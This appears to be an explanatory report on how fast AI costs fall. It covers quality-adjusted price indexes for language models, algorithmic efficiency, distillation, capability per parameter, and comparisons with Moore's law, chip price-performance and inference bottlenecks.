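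The study covers text and code models that developers sell for use in other software. It combines 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The scale works much like the ECI, and the two rank models in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.93. One unit on the study's scale is one standard deviation of capability.

The extra price for a better model changes over time, so Zhu fits the regression to 13 months of data at a time, moves the window forward by a month, and links the results. If the capability estimates are accurate, a model one unit more capable cost about 3.5 times as much in the earliest window and 1.9 times as much in the latest.

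The main estimate is that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.51 a year in logs between January 2025 and July 2026. All of this fall came from better models. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but their average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations, which is equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year in the regression.

Most of the fall happened in three months. The largest drop, 29% of the total, came in September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the panel. February, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered, accounted for 20%, and May, when GPT-4.1 mini and nano entered, accounted for 14%. In each of these months, models already on sale moved the log of the index by at most 0.002. A matched-model index can't capture these drops because it leaves out the new models that caused them.

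The decline stopped in January 2026. From then to July, the log of the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. It had fallen by 0.81, or 56%, in the previous eleven months. The average rate of 0.51 a year therefore describes neither period well, and Zhu warns against using it as a forecast. The end date may also matter, because OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna on 30 July, probably too late to affect the July prices.

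Even if the July prices had included the 80% cut, the average price would have fallen by only about half a percent. The index covers 295 listings in July and does not weight them by how many people use each model.

### How the rate depends on the capability scale

Some models have only a few benchmark scores, so the estimates of their capability contain random errors, which tend to flatten the gradient β. If some models look more capable than they are, their prices will seem low for their capability, and a better model will appear to command a smaller premium. With a smaller β, the index adjusts less for improvement and falls more slowly.

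Zhu handles these errors in three ways. The simplest treats each capability estimate as exact and gives a log rate of 0.89 a year. Regression calibration pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that appeared in the same month, and gives 0.75. The method Zhu chose before running the analysis draws 20 plausible capabilities for each model and combines the results. The draws don't take price into account, which weakens the gradient to about 61% of its original size and lowers the rate to 0.51. Zhu doesn't know which method is right for these data, so the headline figure of 0.51 reflects a cautious choice and may not be the most accurate of the three.

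The choice of benchmarks matters as much. Ten benchmarks, which Zhu calls anchors, connect the scores of older models with those of newer ones. If an anchor's questions were in the training data of newer models, those models would score higher on it than expected from their other results. The ideal check would compare models released before and after each benchmark came out, but seven of the ten are older than nearly every model in the data. Zhu therefore compared models released in different years, allowing for how scores flatten out near 100%.

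Six of the nine anchors with enough data worked differently for newer models: GPQA Diamond, MMLU and four tests of common sense, school science and arithmetic. The newer models may have seen the questions, but they also differ from older models in other ways that could explain the result. GPQA Diamond is also one of the main benchmarks in the cheapest-model studies, so any problem with it affects their results too.

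Removing the six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it slowed the index. The old and new rankings have a correlation of 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order. The table gives log rates per year with 95% intervals, and a negative rate means that prices rose.

| Treatment of errors | All ten anchors | Without the suspect six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
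| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

A hedonic index depends on how far apart the models are in quality as well as on their order, so it can change a lot even when the ranking doesn't. Suppose one set of tests scores model C from the example at 2.8 and another scores it at 1.2. In both cases A is the weakest and B the strongest. At 2.8, C is almost as good as B for about a quarter of the price, and the index falls by 50%. At 1.2, C is barely better than A and costs the same, so the index falls by only 8%.

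Removing the six benchmarks changed the distances differently in Zhu's data. Average capability still rose by about as much, but the gradient halved, so the same improvement in quality counted for half as much. If the estimates are treated as exact, one extra standard deviation of capability went with a price 2.7 times as high when the six benchmarks were included and 1.6 times as high when they were not.

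The range from 0.34 to 0.89 corresponds to a fall of 29% to 59% a year. All six central estimates are well above the 0.07 that matched models give, which is good evidence that matched models miss most of the decline. The evidence for any particular rate is much weaker. Without the suspect benchmarks, two of the three intervals include no fall in quality-adjusted prices.

### The price of a completed task

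An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported a log rate of 0.73 a year and a result for the price per completed task. The November 2026 version replaces the rate and withdraws the per-task result.

The 0.73 figure included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. Changing the source replaced almost the entire list of offers, and the index dropped sharply. But the median price change was zero among the 203 models priced in both July and August, so the drop mainly reflected the change of source. After seeing this, Zhu ended the period in July, which departed from a rule fixed in advance. Zhu discloses this and reports both results, and the reason for departing from the rule is convincing.

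The per-task price depends on how many tokens a model uses to complete a task. Artificial Analysis counted the tokens each model used on a fixed set of tasks, but only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. Of three versions of the resulting index, one rises by 0.31 a year, one rises by 0.79 and one falls by 0.48, and all three intervals include zero. These data therefore can't show whether a completed task of constant quality became cheaper.

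### The OECD's index

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has its own quality-adjusted price index. Its researchers collect each model's catalogue price from cloud providers' public websites and match it with published benchmark results (OECD, *AIKoD data*). *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reported that this index had fallen by about 80% in two years.

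Zhu dates the fall to between March 2023 and January 2025 and converts it to a log rate of 0.88 a year. This is a factor of 2.4 a year, at the top of Zhu's own range. The OECD figure combines language models with other types, such as image generators, weighted by an assumed pattern of demand. It also covers an earlier period, when prices probably fell faster, so its similarity to Zhu's estimate doesn't show that either index is right.

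André and colleagues also tracked the models that offered the best performance for their price, and found that cheaper and better models replaced about 30% of them every month. At that rate, a customer who chose one of these models in January would probably have a better option by spring, but a matched-model index would miss nearly all of this improvement.

OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that a newer version of the index, which covers only language models, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The percentage is about the same as in the earlier study, but the fall took 27 months instead of 22, so the log rate is only about 0.7 a year, or about a halving each year. The number of active language models in the data rose from 22 to 453 over the same 27 months.

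This index also uses prices per token, and the OECD cautions that agents need far more tokens per task than earlier systems did. The index therefore doesn't track the cost of completing a task, which Zhu's withdrawn result was meant to measure.

### Why these rates are so far below 13x

Emberson and Roodman estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 13 a year. That is a log rate of 2.56, five times Zhu's main estimate. The table compares the main results. Its last row measures the cost per question, and all the others use the price per token.

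| What the rate measures | Period | Log rate | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu: same models over time | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 0.07 | 1.07x |
| Zhu: all models, adjusted for quality | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 0.51 | 1.67x |
| Zhu: cheapest model in the upper half of the January 2025 range | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 0.46 | 1.6x |
| Zhu: cheapest model in the top quarter of that range | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 0.84 | 2.3x |
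| OECD: language models, adjusted for quality | Jan 2024 to Apr 2026 | About 0.7 | 2x |
| OECD: all types of model, adjusted for quality | Mar 2023 to Jan 2025 | 0.88 | 2.4x |
| Emberson and Roodman: cheapest way to reach a score | Since 2023 | 2.56 | 13x |

In Zhu's data, surprisingly little of the gap arises because a market average includes many poor-value models while Emberson and Roodman follow only the best deal. Among models more capable than the median model of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by 0.46 a year, slower than the market average. For models above the top quarter of that range, it fell by 0.84.

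These two rates are rough. The second ranges from 0.22 to 1.45 depending on which plausible capabilities one uses, and only seven models were above the higher threshold at the start. The thresholds also aren't new records, and prices fall fastest for newly reached scores. Even so, the whole range is well below 2.56, so the gap must have other causes.

One candidate is the number of tokens. If the lowest price per token fell by 0.84 a year in logs, the number of tokens needed to reach a given score would have to fall by 1.72, a factor of 5.6, for the cost per question to fall 13-fold in a year. Falls of that size happen, as in Denain's FrontierMath example, where token use fell about ninefold in eight months.

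But counting tokens can also lower the estimated rate of price decline, depending on which models are compared. This is partly why Gundlach and colleagues found slower falls than Epoch's earlier study. Zhu's per-task data can't show whether counting tokens would raise or lower the 13x estimate, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that had the lowest price at some score.

The different periods may account for some of the gap. Zhu's main estimate starts in January 2025, after some of the steepest early price cuts, and includes seven months without a fall. However, extending the data back to February 2024 doesn't produce a faster rate. A single regression over the longer period gives 0.26 a year, with an interval that includes zero. This result is weak evidence either way, because the regression assumes a constant gradient and the gradient changed.

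All these studies use list prices, which is a limitation but doesn't explain why their results differ. Large customers negotiate discounts in private, and neither Zhu nor anyone else outside the companies can observe what they pay. Actual prices have fallen faster than every rate in the table if discounts have grown over time, and more slowly if discounts have shrunk.

Zhu's main index gives a model with no customers the same weight as GPT-5 mini. For 56 models, Zhu also had 2025 usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can use models from many developers. When each model counted equally, the quality-adjusted price of these models fell by 1.94 a year in logs, or about 7x. It fell by 3.07, or about 22x, when Zhu weighted them by the tokens customers used, which is faster than Emberson and Roodman's average.

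This suggests that the low rates for the whole catalogue come largely from models that few people use. Customers who switch to better deals would save much more than the average listing implies. But the evidence is limited. The sample covers one year, in which prices fell unusually fast, and the interval around the weighted rate runs from 1.70 to 4.06. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than a company that has built its software around one supplier. A deflator for the whole market would need the same kind of usage records from the large developers and cloud providers, which don't publish them.

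## How much computation a given result needs

The MIT study of benchmark costs found that running models became about 3x more efficient each year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and shrinking profit margins. Most research looks at training instead, because the computation needed for training largely determines who can build a given model.

### Efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a given result. Researchers count computation in operations, which are single additions or multiplications, so a faster or cheaper chip doesn't change the measure. The name is slightly misleading, because the measure also includes gains from better training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less computation than GPT-4.5 but which scores higher on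 GPQA Diamond and other benchmarks.

Effective compute combines efficiency with the amount of computation:

- effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations. A year later, its methods are three times as efficient, and it uses five times as many operations to train a new model. Its effective compute has grown 15-fold, meaning that it would have needed 1.5 × 10^26 operations to match the new model with the old methods. In natural logs, the growth is 1.61 from more computation plus 1.10 from better methods, so better methods account for 41% of it. The developer could also match last year's model with a third of the operations.

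In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This combines a 300,000-fold increase in physical computation with a 25-fold gain from better methods.

The cost of reaching a given result can fall faster than the computation it needs. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, had fallen tenfold. In a public contest to reach the same accuracy cheaply, the cost fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, because entrants also gained from cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of each chip.

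### Estimates from past models

The same study's main result uses AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, as its baseline. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs in the ImageNet collection. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until each one matched that accuracy, and counted the operations. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or grown 1.7x a year. That network used half as many operations per pass through the photographs and needed 22 times fewer passes.

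Even this fairly controlled measurement depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. A small change in how quickly the later networks adjusted their weights often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

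Retraining hundreds of language models this way would be far too expensive. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) instead fitted a statistical model to published results from 2012 to 2023, using each language model's size, training data and date to estimate how well it predicted text. They found that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months (interval 5 to 14 months). This is a gain of 2.8x a year (interval 1.8x to 5.3x), close to the 2x to 6x that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes. The gain over the whole period was about 22,000-fold.

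The interval was probably too narrow. With updated data, it runs from 1.5x to 64x, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The statistical model also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most computation also have the best methods, the regression can't separate the effects of the two. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than the estimate.

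In late 2025, Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors made a new estimate using the scale that combines many benchmarks. They first measured how much capability extra computation adds by comparing models within a family, such as Meta's Llama models, which share their methods but differ in computation. They then attributed any improvement between families that computation couldn't explain to better methods.

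The result depends heavily on that first step. Suppose this year's models score 4 points higher than last year's with the same computation. If ten times the computation raises scores by 5 points within a family, the improvement is equivalent to using 10^(4/5), or 6.3, times as much computation. If it raises them by 10 points, the improvement is equivalent to only 2.5 times as much, and if it raises them by 2.5 points, 40 times. Epoch had just 12 Llama models for this step. Its main estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, with an interval from 2 to 50.

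Comparing just two models gives a figure at the lower end of this range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates from this pair that methods improved 2x to 5x a year.

### Why copying a result gets cheaper faster

A more direct method is to pick a score and list the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, as the price studies do with dollars. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. Across the score levels he used, the computation needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16x a year. The average, using weights he chose, was about 60x. His overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

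These lists are short and can give absurd rates. One of Scher's score levels gives 30,000x a year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold fall every month would compound to 244 million-fold in a year. More likely, Grok 4 had used an unusually large amount of computation for its ability. When Epoch AI tried the direct method on its own scale, different scores gave rates from 2x to 400x, with a median of 10x.

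| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly factor | Interval or range | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Accuracy on photographs | 1.7x | None given | 0.54 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Accuracy at predicting text | 2.8x | 1.8x to 5.3x | 1.04 |
| Epoch AI, main method | Score on a joint scale | 6x | 2x to 50x | 1.79 |
| Epoch AI, direct method | Score on a joint scale | 10x | 2x to 400x | 2.30 |
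| Scher's overall guess, 2023–2025 | Score on a benchmark index | 20x | 2x to 200x | 3.00 |

Some of the spread is noise, but the studies also measure different things. Scher measures how quickly the computation needed to reproduce a known result falls. Someone forecasting the best models needs to know how much better a model the same amount of computation will produce next year, and there are good reasons to expect slower progress on that measure.

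A developer that is catching up can train its model on the leading model's outputs, but the leader has no better model to learn from. Training on those outputs greatly reduces the computation needed to reach a known capability, but it doesn't let anyone surpass the leader with the same amount of computation. Followers also know that the result is possible and often have a good idea of how to get it. As in the price studies, the first model on each list may have been wasteful, which would exaggerate the saving from new methods.

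Reasoning models reach higher scores partly by using more tokens per answer. Scher counts each model's best score at its highest reasoning setting, so part of the reduction he measures in training computation is offset by the extra computation needed to use the model.

The fast rates are the relevant ones for estimating how soon others can build a dangerous model after the first developer does. But they would greatly overstate how much progress a fixed budget can produce in the best models.

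### Removing the improvements one at a time

Past models can't show which changes in method mattered, because developers made many of them at once. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a small, modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version (a test called an ablation), and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well.

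Most of the components they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. These included the optimizer, which adjusts the weights, and normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network from growing or shrinking too much. The researchers also compared two whole designs, the LSTM and the Transformer. An LSTM, the older design, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of it. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models since 2017, can use every earlier token directly when it processes each new one.

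Multiplying the separate gains predicts a saving of 21.7x over the LSTM. When the researchers made all the changes together, they saved only 7.9x, because the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for changes they did not test are about 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, up to 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9x gives about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

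Much of that factor appears once the experiment covers models of different sizes. The researchers trained each design at sizes from 1.6 million to between 20 and 29 million parameters, and fitted this equation:

- avoidable error = A / C^α

C is the training computation, and avoidable error is the part of the prediction error that a perfect model would not make. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so halving the avoidable error takes about 1,700 times as much computation with the Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale: the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. A Transformer without the post-2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, so those components help about equally at every scale.

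Developers also have to decide how to divide computation between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 paper recommended spending most additional computation on larger models, but DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow together. The choice between these approaches hardly matters for small models but becomes expensive for very large ones.

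Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7x | 16% |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The reconstructed total is only 15% of 22,000x, though it is 81% on a log scale. The paper converts its total to 2.1x a year over eleven years, compared with 2.8x a year for Ho and colleagues. These rates cover different periods, because at 2.8x a year it takes less than ten years to reach 22,000x. Over eleven years, a 22,000-fold gain is 2.5x a year, which is closer to the paper's 2.1x.

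The reconstruction depends on a very long extrapolation. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the models were thousands of times smaller than the leading ones of 2023. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller than measured, the total falls to 485x, and if it is 25% larger, the total rises to 35,860x. Researchers also spent years finding the best settings for large Transformers, and nobody has done the same for LSTMs, which might scale better and narrow the gap with equal effort. The experiments give good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the total of 3,360x could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

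### Why one yearly rate can mislead

If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, measured efficiency can rise for years without any new invention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models. If the Transformer's advantage was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the usual method would show a further tenfold gain in efficiency, or 39% a year.

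The rate also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x, a growth rate of zero. Both figures are correct, but only the second is evidence about whether next year's methods will be better than today's.

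Gundlach and colleagues put the total efficiency gain over the decade at perhaps 20x for someone training a model with 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards. Developers with the largest budgets saw gains in the thousands. A university group therefore can't assume that the computation it needs for a given result will fall by the average of threefold each year. If the largest training runs stop growing, measured efficiency will probably grow more slowly too, even if the number of new ideas stays the same.

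### Better data and distillation

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect any gain from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that such gains explain most of the progress forecasters attribute to algorithms.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They collected a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of recipe and collection, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection contained text that a trained classifier had selected from a far larger share of the web as most likely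 to improve a model.

With a budget of 10^19 operations, the newer text reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. On a log scale, the text contributed about twice as much as the recipe. Using both reduced computation about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold expected if the two savings multiplied. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because separate effects explain 88% of the variation in test scores at one budget, but the savings in computation clearly overlap.

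They warn that the balance could differ for large models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so the quality of its training text matters a lot. A large model has capacity for mediocre text as well, and there isn't enough excellent text to use all of that capacity. Many changes in model design also stopped very large training runs from failing, a benefit this experiment can't measure.

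The falling cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, gives a rough check. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this fall could combine 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8x from better data. The author chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that modest gains in each area are enough to explain the total. The factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40x, or 1.7x a year.

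Distillation can produce larger savings. An ordinary model trains on text, which shows only one continuation of each passage. In distillation, a smaller "student" model trains to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher" model, which can be the probability it gives to every possible next token or complete worked answers. Each example gives the student far more information, and the student doesn't have to find a way to solve the problem from scratch. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled version of Google's BERT language model, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much computation to train.

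That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if we count only the student's training. But someone had to train BERT first, and the two together took 103% of the original computation. Only the developers who come after the first one save computation, which is a large part of why catching up looks so much faster than progress at a fixed budget.

Distillation also reduces the computation needed to run a model, because the student is smaller. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes it as the main reason for the 3x yearly gain in the efficiency of running models. As the largest models improve, the small ones trained on their outputs improve too. This is plausible, but developers rarely say which models they distilled, so nobody outside the companies can measure how much of the gain comes from distillation.

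Training to the test is another possible explanation, as it is for falling prices. In the table of estimates, the two lowest rates come from recognising photographs and predicting text, while the higher rates all come from benchmark scores, which developers try much harder to improve. Training to the test could account for some of that difference, as could real progress in the later stages of training, which the text-prediction estimates leave out. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on GPQA Diamond and MATH as they would have from about ten times the training computation. It guesses that correcting for training to the test should lower the estimates only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

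Epoch's review puts the overall rate across all stages of training at about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. At 10x a year, methods would have improved about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. New algorithms alone can't plausibly explain that. Better data and the Transformer's growing advantage explain it more easily, and data probably mattered more recently, because models kept improving during a year in which Epoch saw little growth in training computation. These studies can't determine how much each factor contributed at the frontier.

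### What fits into a small model

Developers have also learned to get more out of each parameter. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, summarise the "densing law", which a group at Tsinghua University proposed after studying 29 open-weight models. The law concerns capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model actually has. If a model with 4 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 8 billion, its density is 2. The law says that the logarithm of the highest density rises in a straight line:

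- ln(highest density) = A × time + B

The group found that capability per parameter doubled about every 3.3 months, and other summaries give 3.5 months. At those rates it grows 11x to 12x a year, so a model would need less than a tenth of the parameters to match one from a year earlier.

Density can't keep doubling every 3.5 months for long. A common illustration of this law describes a much slower trend. It says that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023, which is a 10-fold rise in density. Doubling every 3.5 months for three years would raise density about 1,250-fold, so a model with 56 million parameters would be enough to match the 2023 model.

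The law also averages over abilities that may behave very differently. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) separates procedures from facts. A procedure such as long division is short and works for any pair of numbers, so a smaller model can learn it with better training. A fact, such as the year a particular museum opened, doesn't follow from anything else the model has learned. Specifying one of the roughly 500 years since 1500 takes about nine bits of information, and experiments suggest that a model stores two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. By one estimate, memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters.

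Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from well-known facts to the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Li then tested whether newer models answered more questions correctly than older ones of the same size, using 100 open-weight models with known release dates. If the densing law applied to facts, the share of correct answers at a given size should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.33.

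The measured rate corresponds to density doubling about every three years, or every 14 months at the top of the interval. The result is compatible with some progress, but not with a rate close to the densing law's.

The paper is a preprint by one author at a company, and its questions deliberately cover facts that a model can't guess. It also doesn't prove that small models have no room for more facts, because their developers may have concentrated on mathematics and programming, which sell better than knowledge of obscure facts. But the difference between 1.29 and 0.13 is large, and the theory of storage gives a good reason to expect it.

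Facts also take up memory even in models that need little computation. For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that the total number of parameters predicts factual knowledge better than the number used for each token. Such a model can be fast and cheap to run, but it still needs enough memory to hold all its parameters, which is a problem on a home computer or phone.

A small new model that matches an older, much larger one on a mathematics exam will therefore probably get fewer obscure facts right. Searching the web or a company's documents can make up for some of this, provided the model has access to them and uses them when needed. The benchmarks behind most estimates of falling cost test reasoning in mathematics, science and programming, so those estimates apply best to the abilities that are easiest to fit into a small model. The cost of getting broad knowledge from a model without a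 search tool will probably fall more slowly.

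## Comparing AI with Moore's law and other technologies

Measures of algorithmic efficiency exclude improvements in chips, which people often use as a yardstick for AI progress. After Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13x a year, Tom's Hardware reported that the price of AI was falling faster than Moore's law, and the Spanish technology site Xataka wrote that AI was getting cheaper much faster than chips. Whether these claims are right depends on which AI price and which measure of chip progress one compares.

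### What Moore's law covers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first described the pattern in 1965. His original version tracked the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Packaging raised the cost per component on chips with fewer components, and manufacturing defects raised it on chips with more. According to Eurasia Review's *Moore’s Law And The Price Of A Useful Answer*, the cheapest number of components per chip was about 50 at the time and had been doubling every year. Moore changed the pace to every two years in 1975.

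The familiar version of Moore's law is that the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years, which is growth of 1.41x a year, or a log rate of 0.35. It doesn't cover a chip's speed, cost or usefulness, and these no longer improve together. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* reports that clock speeds have been flat since 2004. It also cites industry estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen, although the number of transistors per chip kept growing.

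Design can matter more than transistor size. Google's third-generation TPU, a chip built for neural networks, could do two to four times as many operations per second as Nvidia's V100, even though the V100 was made with a more advanced manufacturing process.

### How much computing a dollar buys

A price for AI is easier to compare with a price for computing. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* summarises the economist William Nordhaus's 2007 work on long-run computing costs as showing that they fell faster in some periods than Moore's original prediction implied. Epoch's comparison uses a series in which computing became 1.51x cheaper a year between 1940 and 2001, a log rate of 0.41. This compounds to a fall of about 80 billion-fold over the whole period. The first two decades of the series came before integrated circuits, so the trend is older than Moore's law.

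Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with an interval of 36% to 66%. The log rate is 0.40, almost the same as for computing between 1940 and 2001. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip doesn't score higher just for working with shorter, less precise numbers.

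Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also a log rate of 0.40 a year.

The recent growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on Nvidia's H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell. In the last quarter of 2025, they spent $48 billion on Blackwell's GB200 and GB300 and only $0.6 billion on the H100 and H200.

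As with language models, almost all of the improvement came from new products. Epoch prices an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a log rate of decline of 0.07 a year. Zhu found the same rate for AI models that stayed on sale.

These figures rely on the peak performance in each chip's specifications, which real software rarely reaches. They also mix two kinds of price. Google and Amazon did not sell their chips directly in this period, so Epoch uses what they paid their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300, but an outside customer could not have bought one at that price.

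### The same chips against different AI prices

The table shows the log rates of several AI prices from earlier sections, divided by the chips' rate of 0.40. The brackets show how Zhu's estimate varies with the choice of benchmarks and the treatment of errors.

| What the AI rate measures | Log rate | Speed relative to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Models that stay on sale (Zhu) | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| Whole market, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 0.51 (0.34 to 0.89) | 1.3 (0.9 to 2.2) |
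| Score first reached two years ago (Emberson and Roodman) | 1.55 | 3.9 |
| Fixed score on GPQA Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.67 | 4.2 |
| Fixed score, average of five benchmarks (Emberson and Roodman) | 2.56 | 6.4 |
| Newly reached score (Emberson and Roodman) | 4.32 | 10.8 |

A 13x yearly fall in price is about six times as fast as the improvement in chips, while the market-wide price index falls about 1.3 times as fast as chips improve. Both figures can be right because the first tracks the best deal available and the second tracks prices across the whole market.

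There is good evidence that the best deals in AI have improved faster than chips, but not that the market as a whole has. Even with the chip trend's interval of 36% to 66% a year, the 13x price fall for the best deals is five to eight times as fast. The market-wide result is much less certain. Given the statistical interval around Zhu's main estimate, the index may have fallen anywhere from about a quarter as fast as chips improved to more than twice as fast.

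The periods also differ, since the chip data and Zhu's index overlap only in 2025. Adjusting for inflation matters less. Without the adjustment, chip performance per dollar grew 45% a year, which would raise the two ratios to about 6.9 and 1.4.

The cost of computing can also rise for companies that rent chips while it falls for those that buy them. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon raised the price of an hour on an H100 from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October 2026, an increase of 15%. Meanwhile, newer chips offered buyers better value.

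### Why operations per second misstate inference

To generate a token, a chip must read the model's weights from memory before its processor can do arithmetic on them. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an example with 20 H100s and a model that takes up 1.6 terabytes. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds. The processors therefore use about 0.2% of their capacity, and doubling their speed would make almost no difference.

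Providers get around this by serving many customers at once, because reading the weights once can produce a token for each of them. With about 500 simultaneous requests, the arithmetic in this example would take as long as reading the weights. Long inputs make this harder because the model stores intermediate results for all the text in a request and has to read them separately for each customer.

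Serving more requests together also lowers the cost per token but makes each customer wait longer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculates this trade-off from four limits: arithmetic, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves from memory), network bandwidth between chips, and delays. A chip therefore has no single inference speed, and faster arithmetic may not help if one of the other limits is the bottleneck.

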